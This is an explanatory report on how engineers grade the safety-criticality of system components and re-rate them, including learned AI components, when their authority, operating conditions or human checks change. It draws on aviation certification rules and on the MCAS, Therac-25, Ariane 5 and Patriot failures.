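# Reassessing the Safety-Criticality Level of an AI Component When Its Role Grows

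## What is a safety-criticality level, and what does it assume?

A safety-criticality level is a grade that engineers give to a machine's function according to the harm its failure could cause. The grade determines how rigorously they must build and check the component that performs the function. An aircraft's cabin reading light and the computer that moves its tail surfaces may use similar chips, but a fault in the light inconveniences a passenger, while a fault in the computer can kill everyone aboard. Aviation, rail, process industry, carmaking and medicine all have such scales.

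Engineers usually set the level during design, but the component's job can grow over its years in service. This happens easily with a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour its makers fitted to data instead of writing out as rules. The same trained model can advise a person one year and act without one the next. Scope expansion is growth in a component's authority, operating conditions, users or purpose after engineers have set its level. Re-rating means repeating the analysis that set the level, and changing the level if the result differs. Whether scope expansion should lead to re-rating depends on the assumptions behind the original level.

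### From function to level

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the procedure for large aircraft in detail. Engineers start with a function, which they define by what the aircraft needs done, not by the equipment that does it. They then list the ways the function can fail. The list can be short even for a complex system. For example, a system that predicts windshear (a sudden change of wind, dangerous near the ground) may contain complex software, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and no prediction at all. For each failure, the engineers work out the effect on the aircraft, the crew, the passengers and anyone nearby, and assign one of five severity classes. In the simplest case, the most severe class assigned to any of the function's failures determines the level. Aviation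 engineers call this analysis a functional hazard assessment, or hazard assessment for short.

Boeing's safety analysis of the stabiliser trim on the 737 MAX, the system that adjusts the angle of the horizontal tail, follows this pattern. For each function, Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if it became unavailable or worked wrongly. They took account of the phase of flight, the connected systems, and the workload the failure would put on the crew over the longest flight and the longest diversion. They carried over some gradings unchanged from the previous model, the 737 NG, and revised others or made them afresh. Carrying a grading over saves effort, and it is sound as long as the function still does the same job in the same surroundings.

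The procedure grades what depends on the code rather than the code itself. The level also doesn't depend on whether a rule requires the equipment. The FAA notes that some required equipment, such as position lights, may have only minor failures, while an automatic flight system that no rule requires may have catastrophic ones. The same reasoning applies to learned components. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers derive each component's safety requirements from how it could contribute to hazards in the whole system.

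For example, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace built a small neural network for a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests good cruising altitudes to the pilot. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that it has design assurance level D, the second lowest of aviation's five, because it only recommends and the pilot always stays in the loop. Suppose an airline connected the same network, with the same weights, to the autopilot. Engineers would need the hazard assessment, not an inspection of the network, to tell whether level D was still right. The assessment would now have to cover an aircraft that climbs or descends to a wrong altitude unless someone intervenes.

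### The main scales

The table shows four widely used scales. The aviation severity classes and ceilings come from the FAA. The medical definitions are those of the software standard IEC 62304, as summarized by LDRA, a maker of software-testing tools.

| Scale | Level | What the level reflects | Usual ceiling, average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAL, design assurance level (aviation) | A | Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |
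| | B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ |
| | C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| | D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| | E | No safety effect | None |
| SIL, safety integrity level (industry, rail) | 1 to 4 | How much risk the safety function must remove; 4 is the strictest | Not applicable |
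| ASIL, automotive safety integrity level | A to D | Severity, exposure and the driver's chance of keeping control; D is the strictest | Not applicable |
| Medical software class | A | No injury possible | Not applicable |
| | B | Injury possible, but not serious injury | Not applicable |
| | C | Death or serious injury possible | Not applicable |

The letters are easy to confuse because A is the strictest level in aviation but the least strict in cars and medicine. A supplier also can't convert one scale into another by matching their highest and lowest levels. The Association for Advancing Automation's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety* warns that ASIL and SIL differ in how engineers derive them and in the hardware measures and validation they require. *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards* (Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues, 2019) compares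 six software standards and offers its equivalences only as tentative. A component that moves from a factory to a car therefore needs a new rating, even if its old one was high.

The medical classes may also change. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft that would replace the three classes with two levels of process rigour, one for the old class A and one for B and C together. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, reported that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments and was preparing a second draft, and that publication could come as late as 2029. Classes A to C remain in force until the new edition is published.

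The aviation ceilings apply to a failure of the function from any cause, and they come from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The FAA has kept the figures because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable, but it does not treat them as targets for the accident rate. The figures also do not replace judgement, because a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

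Engineers cannot test complex software in every state it might enter, so they cannot simply measure its failure rate and compare it with the allowed maximum. Instead, they use development assurance, which is planned work meant to find mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The level determines how much of this work they must do.

### What a higher level requires

The aviation software standard DO-178C sets more objectives at higher levels, and someone other than the item's author must verify some of them. Level E has no objectives. Level D has 26, two of which require independent verification. Level C has 62, with five verified independently; level B has 69, with 18; and level A has 71, with 30. Moving from D to C more than doubles the number of objectives, while moving from B to A adds only two but requires independent verification for 12 more. A developer who has kept good records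 may be able to add missing tests later, but independent verification is harder to add because someone else has to redo the original team's own checks.

More severe failures also require a deeper safety analysis. For a minor failure, the FAA generally accepts a hazard assessment with an appraisal of the design and installation. Hazardous and catastrophic failures normally need a detailed analysis, usually a quantitative one. The design must also ensure that no single failure, however improbable, can lead to a catastrophe. A component whose failure is rated hazardous may rely on a single channel. If its new role makes the same failure catastrophic, extra testing can't make up for the missing second channel, so re-rating can require a redesign as well as more paperwork.

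### What the level takes for granted

Severity depends on a function's surroundings, so a level is only as accurate as the engineers' description of those surroundings when they assigned it. The description first covers the component's authority, meaning how far its output acts on the world before a person or another system can stop it. Some military schemes grade authority directly, while civil aviation accounts for it through severity. The cruise-altitude network, for example, has a modest level because it can only make suggestions.

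Often the description also includes a person who catches mistakes. Under the FAA's guidance, engineers may count the crew's ability to notice and correct a failure as reducing its effects, but not as a substitute for sound design. They must verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act in time. They must also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. If the crew can recognise the warning and manage the workload, the analysis assumes they will take the corrective action. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. The analysis therefore counts a human check fully or not at all, and can treat a pilot who catches 99 per cent of errors the same as one who catches them all. The flight manual must contain every crew action that the hazard classification relies on, which leaves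 a written record of the assumption.

A safety-criticality level also assumes certain operating conditions. For automated systems, engineers state these as an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system should work safely. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, divide such a description into parameters with their ranges, such as speed or altitude, and the relations between them, such as how safe landing speed depends on weather. Experts can often write down the ranges, but the relations are much harder to state in advance, and the stated domain is always an approximation of real conditions.

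A learned component has a second boundary, around what the model has learned. Safety claims hold only inside the stated domain, and the model can have gaps even there. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector made for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the stated domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may have too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn some other European sign because of choices made in training.

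Exposure, meaning how often and for how long people depend on the function, is easier to overlook. The FAA's calculations use the fleet's average flight, but its guidance describes a fluid leak that becomes critical only on flights longer than average. The same component can therefore fail with worse consequences on longer routes. A bigger fleet also raises the expected number of accidents, even if the rate per hour stays the same.

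The last assumption is that other safeguards stay in place. An independent system that performs a similar function can make a failure less severe, and in medicine, protective measures outside the software can lower its class, as the Johner Institute explains. Once a safeguard is gone, it can no longer justify a lower level. Several failures that are minor or major on their own can also be hazardous or catastrophic together, so the FAA has engineers examine each function alongside the others. Warnings count as functions too, and under the guidance, losing one is a major failure unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

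### Five ways a role can grow

Scope expansion can break any of these assumptions, and its five main kinds differ in how visible they are. The most visible is an increase in authority, where output that was once advisory now takes effect directly, as when a suggested altitude goes straight to the autopilot. Engineers have to build that connection, so there will be a design change to review.

Widening the operating conditions changes where or when a component does its job, but not the job itself. For example, a vision system that has worked on clear days starts working at night or in rain, or an airline starts using a tool tuned for short routes on transoceanic ones. Often this requires only a new line in an operating manual.

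New users or a new purpose can make a model's errors more harmful even if its inputs stay the same. Suppose a model sorts X-ray images so that a radiologist reads the urgent ones first. Misjudging an image does little harm if the radiologist reads them all by the end of the day. But if a clinic without a radiologist uses the same output to decide whom to send home, the misjudged image may never be reviewed.

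Removing a human or technical check is different because the change happens outside the component. A manager cuts a reviewing post or an engineer retires a backup sensor, while the component's software, connections and conditions stay the same. The component has gained authority under the definition above, because fewer checks now apply to its output, but its own change record has no entry for this.

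Heavier reliance on a component is harder to detect than other growth in its role. Pilots may at first compare every suggested altitude with their own estimate, then stop when they find that the suggestions are nearly always good. The check still exists on paper. The FAA says that credit for crew action should agree with relevant service experience, which gives engineers a reason to look at what crews actually do, but no modification prompts them to look.

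### A small calculation

Suppose a model errs at rate *e*, and the person checking it misses a fraction *m* of its errors. If every missed error does harm, harm occurs at the rate *e* × *m*. If the model errs once in 1,000 decisions and the checker misses one error in 100 (*m* = 0.01), harm occurs once in 100,000 decisions. Without the checker, harm occurs once in 1,000 decisions, a hundred times as often, even though the model hasn't changed. Heavier reliance on the model can also raise *m*. If the checker grows complacent and misses one error in five (*m* = 0.2), harm occurs once in 5,000 decisions, twenty times as often as it did originally.

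The fraction *m* has to describe the checker's performance on the cases that the model gets wrong. A person may do very well on ordinary cases but poorly on these, particularly when the person and the model are given the same blurred image. General proficiency tests will then give too low an estimate of *m*, and therefore of harm.

Many schemes grade by the severity of possible harm, so removing the person who could catch an AI component's errors can raise its level as well as make harm more frequent. Medical software is the clearest example. The Johner Institute notes that the standard has manufacturers assume, when setting the class, that the software will fail. The class therefore depends partly on the safeguards between an error and the patient, and not on how often the model errs.

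Aviation's ceilings on failure rates illustrate the double effect. Suppose a component gives a wrong command once in 10,000 flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. With an attentive pilot, the failure only causes a little extra work, so it is classed as minor. The ceiling for minor failures is 10⁻³, ten times the component's rate. Now suppose the same failure is hazardous without the pilot. The ceiling drops to 10⁻⁷, and the unchanged component's rate is 1,000 times too high.

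The original pass was also less secure than it looked. With *m* at 0.01, uncaught errors occur at 10⁻⁶ per hour, already ten times the ceiling for a hazardous failure. An analysis that assumes the pilot catches every error would not show this, because it leaves out *m*. The requirement to consider a late or missing response should at least lead engineers to ask how often the pilot fails to catch an error, though it does not give them a number. A level that depends heavily on a human check is therefore worth re-examining even before anyone proposes to remove the check.

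### Learned and still learning

So far the model has stayed fixed while its role changed. In its plans for AI, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, a static model that no longer changes once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. The FAA's first approvals will cover only the static kind. With a static model, engineers know exactly what they tested, and they can ask separately whether the model has changed and whether its role has. If developers retrain it and release a new version, that is an ordinary, dated change that someone can review before it enters service.

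A component that learns in use makes the two questions harder to separate. Its error rate can rise or fall from week to week, and experience in a new role will change the behaviour that the old tests examined. A new rating made on the day its role expands would apply only to the version that existed that day.

A frozen model's error rate can still change, because it is an average over the inputs the model receives, and the mix of inputs can change. Hodge and colleagues call one form of this covariate shift, in which the inputs change in frequency while the right answer for any given input stays the same. This happens, for example, when developers train a vision model on daytime images and operators then use it at night. Suppose a frozen model errs on 0.1 per cent of daytime images and 5 per cent of night-time ones. Used only by day, it has an error rate of 0.001. If night-time images become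 30 per cent of its inputs, the rate rises to 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.0157, nearly sixteen times the daytime rate. The people who check its output may also see less well at night, in which case *m* rises along with *e*.

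## What has happened when a system's role grew and its rating did not?

MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, is the best-documented case of a function whose role grew beyond what its hazard analysis covered. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more authority and a wider range of flying conditions but barely changed its view of what a malfunction could do. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and they harshly criticize both Boeing and the FAA, but they quote Boeing's internal records at length and include the company's replies.

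### How MCAS gained authority

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a high-speed windup turn, a test manoeuvre required for certification, pilots felt the control column slacken where the rules call for a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings but found that they did not solve the problem. It turned instead to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which would tilt the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

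At first MCAS could act only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force passed set thresholds, a combination airline flights hardly ever reach. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing's managers approved a version that worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. A tail surface has less effect in slower air, so the larger movement was a reasonable answer to the handling problem. But MCAS could now also act in the first minutes of an ordinary flight, when the crew has little height to recover.

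The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the aircraft that MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount wherever the stabiliser already was. If the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS reset whenever the pilot used the electric trim switch, even to correct the movement, and pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot let go. Two activations that the pilot barely corrected could move the stabiliser by nearly 5 degrees, about eight times the original limit.

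MCAS also took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, switching between them from flight to flight. These sensors stick out of the fuselage near the nose, where birds and jetways can hit them. The House committee cites Bloomberg's count of at least 140 cases of sensor damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s.

Boeing's earlier MCAS, built for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, had more safeguards. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, had limited power to lower the nose, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The airliner's MCAS differed on all four points, so a reviewer would have been wrong to assume that the two systems were much the same.

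### How Boeing rated a malfunction

Boeing's engineers gave unintended MCAS movement different ratings for different parts of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres an aircraft can fly. They rated it major in the normal envelope, according to the Indonesian investigators' findings as AirInsight quotes them. They rated it hazardous in a windup turn, which lies in the wider operational envelope. Neither rating led Boeing to require a second sensor, though a catastrophic rating would have, under the FAA's single-failure rule.

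The hazardous rating depended on how fast pilots reacted. In simulator tests in 2012, one Boeing pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognised the malfunction and dealt with it in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked two test pilots by email whether "hazardous" was appropriate, or whether the team should assume that some pilots would be too slow and "step up to catastrophic". The higher rating would have made the permitted failure rate a hundred times lower. Boeing kept the lower rating, reasoning that pilots were trained to recognise a runaway stabiliser.

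Boeing's engineers raised further doubts before certification. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim inputs. When an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June concluded that other systems would react to the fault, that MCAS was small in comparison, and that no redesign was necessary.

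The chief project engineer later told the House committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had failed to counter it in the simulator. He therefore lacked the facts he needed to ask whether the rating was still appropriate.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar with a newly replaced angle-of-attack sensor that was out of calibration. The official Indonesian inquiry, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, started just after take-off and ran throughout the flight of about 96 minutes. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were wrong, and the first officer found the control column too heavy to hold. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain treated the problem as a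 runaway stabiliser and cut power to the trim motor. When he restored it, the nose-down trimming resumed almost at once, so he cut it again and flew on to Jakarta using manual trim.

This flight is evidence both for and against Boeing's assumption. The procedure the company relied on worked, even though the crew had never heard of MCAS. But the captain used it only after three activations, and since MCAS paused for five seconds between them, he must have taken more than ten seconds to respond. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, also helped by warning him that the aircraft was diving.

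The captain reported some of the faults but did not tell the engineer about the stick shaker or that he had used the cutout switches. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

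### Did Boeing reassess the hazard?

Accounts differ on whether Boeing never repeated the hazard assessment after expanding MCAS, repeated it with wrong assumptions about pilots, or repeated it and failed to tell the FAA. Some evidence suggests that Boeing never formally repeated it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from ten regulatory authorities and NASA, found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed expansion. Boeing's engineers also wrote about the slow test pilot in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The wording stayed almost the same, although two versions predate the redesign and the rest accompany or follow it. A new analysis of a function four times as strong would probably have changed the wording.

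Boeing says its experts did return to the question. It told the House committee that engineers and pilots had considered a faulty sensor causing repeated activation, and had decided that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques. In December 2018 it told the FAA that they had judged repeated activation no worse than a single one. The records of the June 2016 review support this. But by Boeing's own description, the reasoning was in an email summarising a meeting, not in the formal certification records.

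The judgement also relied on an assumption about how pilots would respond, which Boeing had not tested properly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the company's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off, so they could not show whether pilots would pick the right procedure amid those alarms. The crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of the three flights the board examined (the two crashes and the flight from Denpasar). The FAA shares responsibility because the assumption that pilots react within a few seconds came from its guidance. The international panel found no studies to support that guidance.

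Boeing says it told the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff watched the expanded version in flight tests. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general confirmed part of this in 2020. Courthouse News reported his finding that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew of the change, while certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that he also found Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the modifications. Boeing's statement could still be true, because telling a test pilot does not inform the person who checks the hazard analysis.

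According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the FAA first made its own detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash. Several of its certification engineers said they had never before had a full picture of how the function worked. The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve the stabiliser safety analysis, the document most closely related to MCAS, but it gave up that chance to learn more when it handed the approval to Boeing in December 2016.

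In 2013, Boeing employees noted that emphasising that MCAS was new might bring "greater certification and training impact", and they agreed to present it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. The description was technically correct, and Boeing points out that its staff also called MCAS new in communications with regulators. But on the morning managers approved the stronger version, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to let the company drop MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

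Sources also disagree on whether Boeing broke any rule. A draft FAA review in 2019 found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no non-compliance. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned paper, argues that the design did break the rules, chiefly because the regulations require an aircraft to remain safely controllable after any single failure in its flight controls. If the draft review was right, a manufacturer could follow every rule and still certify a function with a rating far too low for its authority.

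The evidence best fits an informal reassessment that relied on untested assumptions about pilots and never reached the FAA staff who judged the hazard. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), gives this reading some support. In the cover letter, the panel's chair asks the FAA whether poor communication helped to hide the consequences of turning a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one, though he does not present this as a finding. The panel also recommended changes to the rules for modified aircraft, and the United States later reformed those rules.

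### How the redesign limited the authority

Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing reduced what MCAS could do. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than a set amount. It allows only one activation each time the angle of attack rises too high. It also stops the stabiliser at a point where the pilot can still control pitch with the column alone. This last change replaces a limit on each movement with a limit on the resulting position, so repeated activations can no longer force the aircraft into a dive.

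The FAA also set the principle that safe flight after a foreseeable failure anywhere in the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew performs a procedure. When Boeing and the FAA reanalysed the system on that basis, they found another possible failure in the flight control computer that neither crash had revealed. It was extremely unlikely, but it too required a prompt response from the pilot. Boeing added a monitor that compares the computers and shuts down false commands.

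The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) records that an independent panel then examined the new design and found it compliant and safe, subject to a list of actions that Boeing and the FAA completed. Boeing mostly removed the extra authority, though it could have kept the stronger function and tried to justify it with more testing and training. Removing authority is an option whenever a system's role has grown beyond its rating.

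### Three older cases

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold in the 1980s. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. The company left most of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the same protection. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the history in 1993 from regulators' files and court records. They found that the company's 1983 safety analysis had excluded software errors. The analysis did include computer faults, but the company put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no apparent justification.

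Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, some of them fatal. In one type of accident, an operator corrected a treatment entry so quickly that the software missed the change. Users of the earlier Therac-20 later found the same fault in its software, but there it had only blown fuses because the hardware stopped the beam. The Therac-25 lacked that hardware protection, so the same error could injure patients.

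The uncrewed Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence. The official inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to code carried over from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, which tracks the rocket's motion. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value its 16-bit variable could hold. The active unit and its backup ran identical software, and both shut down. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

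The Ariane 4 engineers knew that seven variables could overflow in this way. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to save computing capacity and partly because they believed those three values could not grow large enough to matter. They were right about Ariane 4, but nobody repeated the reasoning for Ariane 5. The project partners had also agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so tests against those requirements could not reveal the problem. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

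On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1992 that the Army had designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft and to move often, running for only a few hours at each site. The Dhahran battery was being used against much faster targets and had run for more than 100 hours without a restart.

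Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but stored the fraction one-tenth with a rounding error that lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the clock was wrong by about 0.34 seconds. The radar predicts where a target will appear next and looks only there. The Accounting Office calculated that the search area was off by 55 metres after eight hours and by 687 metres after 100 hours, and that Patriot would lose its target after about 20 hours.

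Army officials had learned of the drift two weeks earlier from Israeli data but assumed no one ran a battery for so long. They warned users about "very long" run times without saying how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

### How much the cases can prove

In each of the three older cases, essentially the same fault was harmless in the old surroundings and dangerous in the new ones. The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25 but did not overdose its patients. The reused code worked on Ariane 4, and a Patriot battery could still track its target after eight hours. These comparisons are good evidence that safety results do not automatically carry over to a new role. MCAS does not allow such a clean comparison, because Boeing changed the software along with its role.

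The cases are weaker evidence for re-rating in particular. MCAS and the Therac-25 software took on a larger role in preventing deaths, so a new hazard assessment could well have raised their levels. In the other two cases, the likelihood of failure changed more than its severity. Losing a rocket's guidance or missing an incoming missile was always serious, so a new assessment might have left the level unchanged. Those engineers needed an impact analysis comparing the old assumptions with the rocket's faster trajectory or the missile-defense system's longer running time.

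Four accidents also can't show how often scope expansion does harm, because investigators study failures and hardly anyone writes up an expansion that went well. If engineers had expanded 10,000 systems without reassessment and four had failed, the failure rate would be one in 2,500. If they had expanded only 40, it would be one in ten, and the inquiry reports would be the same. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were, since the engineer's question about a single sensor was one of a great many raised on a large programme.

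These cases are also only loosely comparable to AI components. None of the four systems contained a learned component, and investigators could trace the Ariane and Patriot failures to particular calculations that an engineer could have checked in advance. A trained network usually has no single variable to check against a new trajectory. MCAS gained authority before the aircraft was certified, while FAA staff were still assigned to review it. An AI component that gains authority after years in service may have no such reviewers, though it will have an operating record that MCAS lacked.

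## How does aviation re-rate a system that has been changed?

Aviation has no single re-rating procedure. A manufacturer that wants to change an approved aircraft must determine how large the change is and which edition of the safety rules applies. Its engineers also assess whether any failure has become more serious, and only that assessment can change a DAL. The process starts from the type certificate, a regulator's approval of an aircraft design together with its operating limitations.

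Suppose a manufacturer connects the level D cruise-altitude adviser to the autopilot. For now, we treat the adviser as ordinary software, because a trained network brings further difficulties.

### Major and minor changes

The first decision is whether the change is major or minor. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, which sets out the US regulations, defines a minor design change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and classes every other change as major. A manufacturer may be able to approve a minor change by an agreed method before it sends the FAA any data. For a major change, it must supply the data and show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules. An expansion of role that is wrongly classed as minor can therefore enter service before the FAA has seen the analysis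 behind it.

The UK took its equivalent rule, 21.A.91, from EU law. Guidance from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), *GM 21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type certificate (TC)*, lists seven conditions, any one of which makes a change major. Several are relevant to scope expansion. A change is major if it alters the operating limitations, requires engineers to reassess a considerable part of the original evidence, or affects a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

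Changing the software level can also make a change major. The CAA's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline* classifies a change as major if the software is "upgraded to or downgraded from Level A, Level B or Level C". This applies only where the effect of a failure is catastrophic, hazardous or major. Moving the adviser from D to C would therefore count, but moving a component from E to D would not. Lowering a level can also count, for example when engineers add an independent monitor and argue that the original software no longer needs Level A. The potential failure is as severe as before, so the regulator has reason to check the argument.

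These tests come first in the procedure, but several depend on how severe a failure would be, which only a hazard assessment can establish. If the manufacturer uses the adviser's old severity rating of minor, the test on software levels does not apply. The autopilot connection should still meet the general test of an appreciable effect on operation, but that test leaves more room for argument. The manufacturer therefore needs at least a draft of the new hazard assessment before it can classify the change properly.

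The CAA's guidance normally classes a change to level A or B code as major, but it exempts changes that only vary a parameter within a range that engineers verified for the previous approval. This exemption makes sense for fine-tuning, but it would not cover an increase like the one in MCAS's authority unless someone had already verified the larger movement.

### Significant and substantial changes

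A major change must then go through a second test, which decides which version of the standards it has to meet. Regulators tighten their standards over time, but an approved aircraft generally keeps the standards of its original approval, known as its certification basis. The US rule requires a change and the areas it affects to meet current standards, with some exceptions, mainly for changes that are not "significant". A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold.

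The FAA applies the criterion about assumptions to the aircraft as a whole, so it may not cover every expansion of one system's scope. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) gives examples such as pressurising an unpressurised fuselage, operating a land-based aeroplane from water, and expanding the operating envelope beyond what the approved design can do. A change to one system can qualify if it affects the whole aircraft, as a move to fly-by-wire controls may. A mistaken assumption about how quickly pilots notice one system's errors might not qualify, even if the system had received a lower DAL because of it.

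Manufacturers must also count earlier changes. The FAA gives the example of an aircraft that gains 5 per cent in weight after earlier increases of 4 and 3 per cent, neither of which led to an updated certification basis. The manufacturer must treat the latest increase as one of about 12 per cent. The count restarts once the relevant standards have been updated. This prevents a manufacturer from dividing one large change into several small ones, at least when the quantity is easy to add up. Increases in an AI component's authority are harder to total because they can't be measured as percentages. For example, an adviser might first display an altitude, then enter it for the pilot to confirm, then act on it if the pilot does nothing for ten seconds. Each step looks modest, even if the combined change is large.

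The FAA's definition of an affected area includes more than the altered parts. Adding a fuel tank can affect the existing tanks by changing how fuel moves through the system. Likewise, a manufacturer that removes a backup sensor should re-examine the unchanged computer that relied on it. The definition therefore covers one of the less visible kinds of scope expansion, provided that someone notices the connection.

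The most extensive changes are classed as "substantial" and require a new type certificate. A change is substantial if it alters the design, power, thrust or weight so much that the manufacturer must investigate almost the whole aircraft's compliance again. An aircraft can grow considerably without reaching that threshold. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) notes that the thrust of the Piper J-3, a light aeroplane, rose by 188 per cent under one type certificate. The committee, whose members came largely from industry, also reviewed two decades of major system changes, such as new flight controls and smaller crews. It concluded that a change to an aircraft's systems would not normally be substantial on its own.

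Neither test sets a DAL. Connecting the adviser to the autopilot would probably not count as a significant change, since the rest of the aircraft stays the same. The manufacturer could then keep using the older rules if the FAA found them adequate, but the adviser's DAL might still have to rise from D to C or higher. Turning a passenger aircraft into a freighter can be a significant change even though most of its software keeps the same DAL. So a finding of "not significant" is not evidence that the old DAL still fits.

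### Repeating the hazard assessment

The methods for setting the level come from two industry documents, ARP4754B on development and ARP4761A on safety assessment. The FAA accepts both as ways to meet its safety rules but does not require them. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice signed in March 2026, lists the six assessments in ARP4761A. Two are functional hazard assessments, one for the aircraft and one for each system. Two preliminary safety assessments test whether a proposed design could meet the resulting requirements, and two final ones check whether the finished design does. Engineers repeat and update all six assessments as the design develops.

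ARP4754B has engineers begin a modification with an impact analysis, which identifies the earlier assessments that the change could invalidate. The autopilot connection adds a failure that the original analysis did not contain, in which the aircraft leaves its altitude without a pilot's command. Engineers have to consider this failure in cruise, near other traffic and over high ground, and ask how soon the crew would notice. If they judge the worst case to be hazardous, a single component that could cause it would need level B, two levels above the adviser's present rating.

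The design can change the required level. ARP4754B assigns levels first to functions and then to the software and hardware items that carry them out, and it allows some lower levels where there is independence. If two independent functions must both go wrong before a catastrophe can happen, developers may build one to level A or both to level B. For a hazardous failure, the choice is one at B or both at C. Any further contributors also have minimum levels. The manufacturer could therefore add an independent monitor that blocks unsafe altitude commands, instead of raising the adviser all the way to B.

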